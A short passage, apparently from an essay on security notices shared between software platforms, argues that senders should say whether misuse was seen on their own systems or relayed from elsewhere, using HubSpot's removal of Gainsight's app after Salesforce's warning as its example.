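The sender should therefore state in each notice whether it saw misuse on its own systems or is passing on someone else's warning, and it should be able to withdraw the notice as quickly as it sent it. Other platforms would then have known, when HubSpot removed Gainsight's app, that HubSpot was reacting to Salesforce's evidence and had found none of its own.
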